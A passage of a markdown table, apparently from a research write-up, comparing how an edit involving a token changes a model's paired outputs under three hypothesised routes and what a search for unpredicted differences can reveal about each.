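| Outcomes over many paired outputs | An alternative often replaces the edited token, with little change afterwards | Later content changes mainly in outputs where the old model used the edited token | Outcomes also change in outputs where the old model never used it |
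| Search for unpredicted differences | May find the replacement words, but not the cause | May find a change of topic or style, but not the cause | May find changes on unrelated prompts, which suggest this route |
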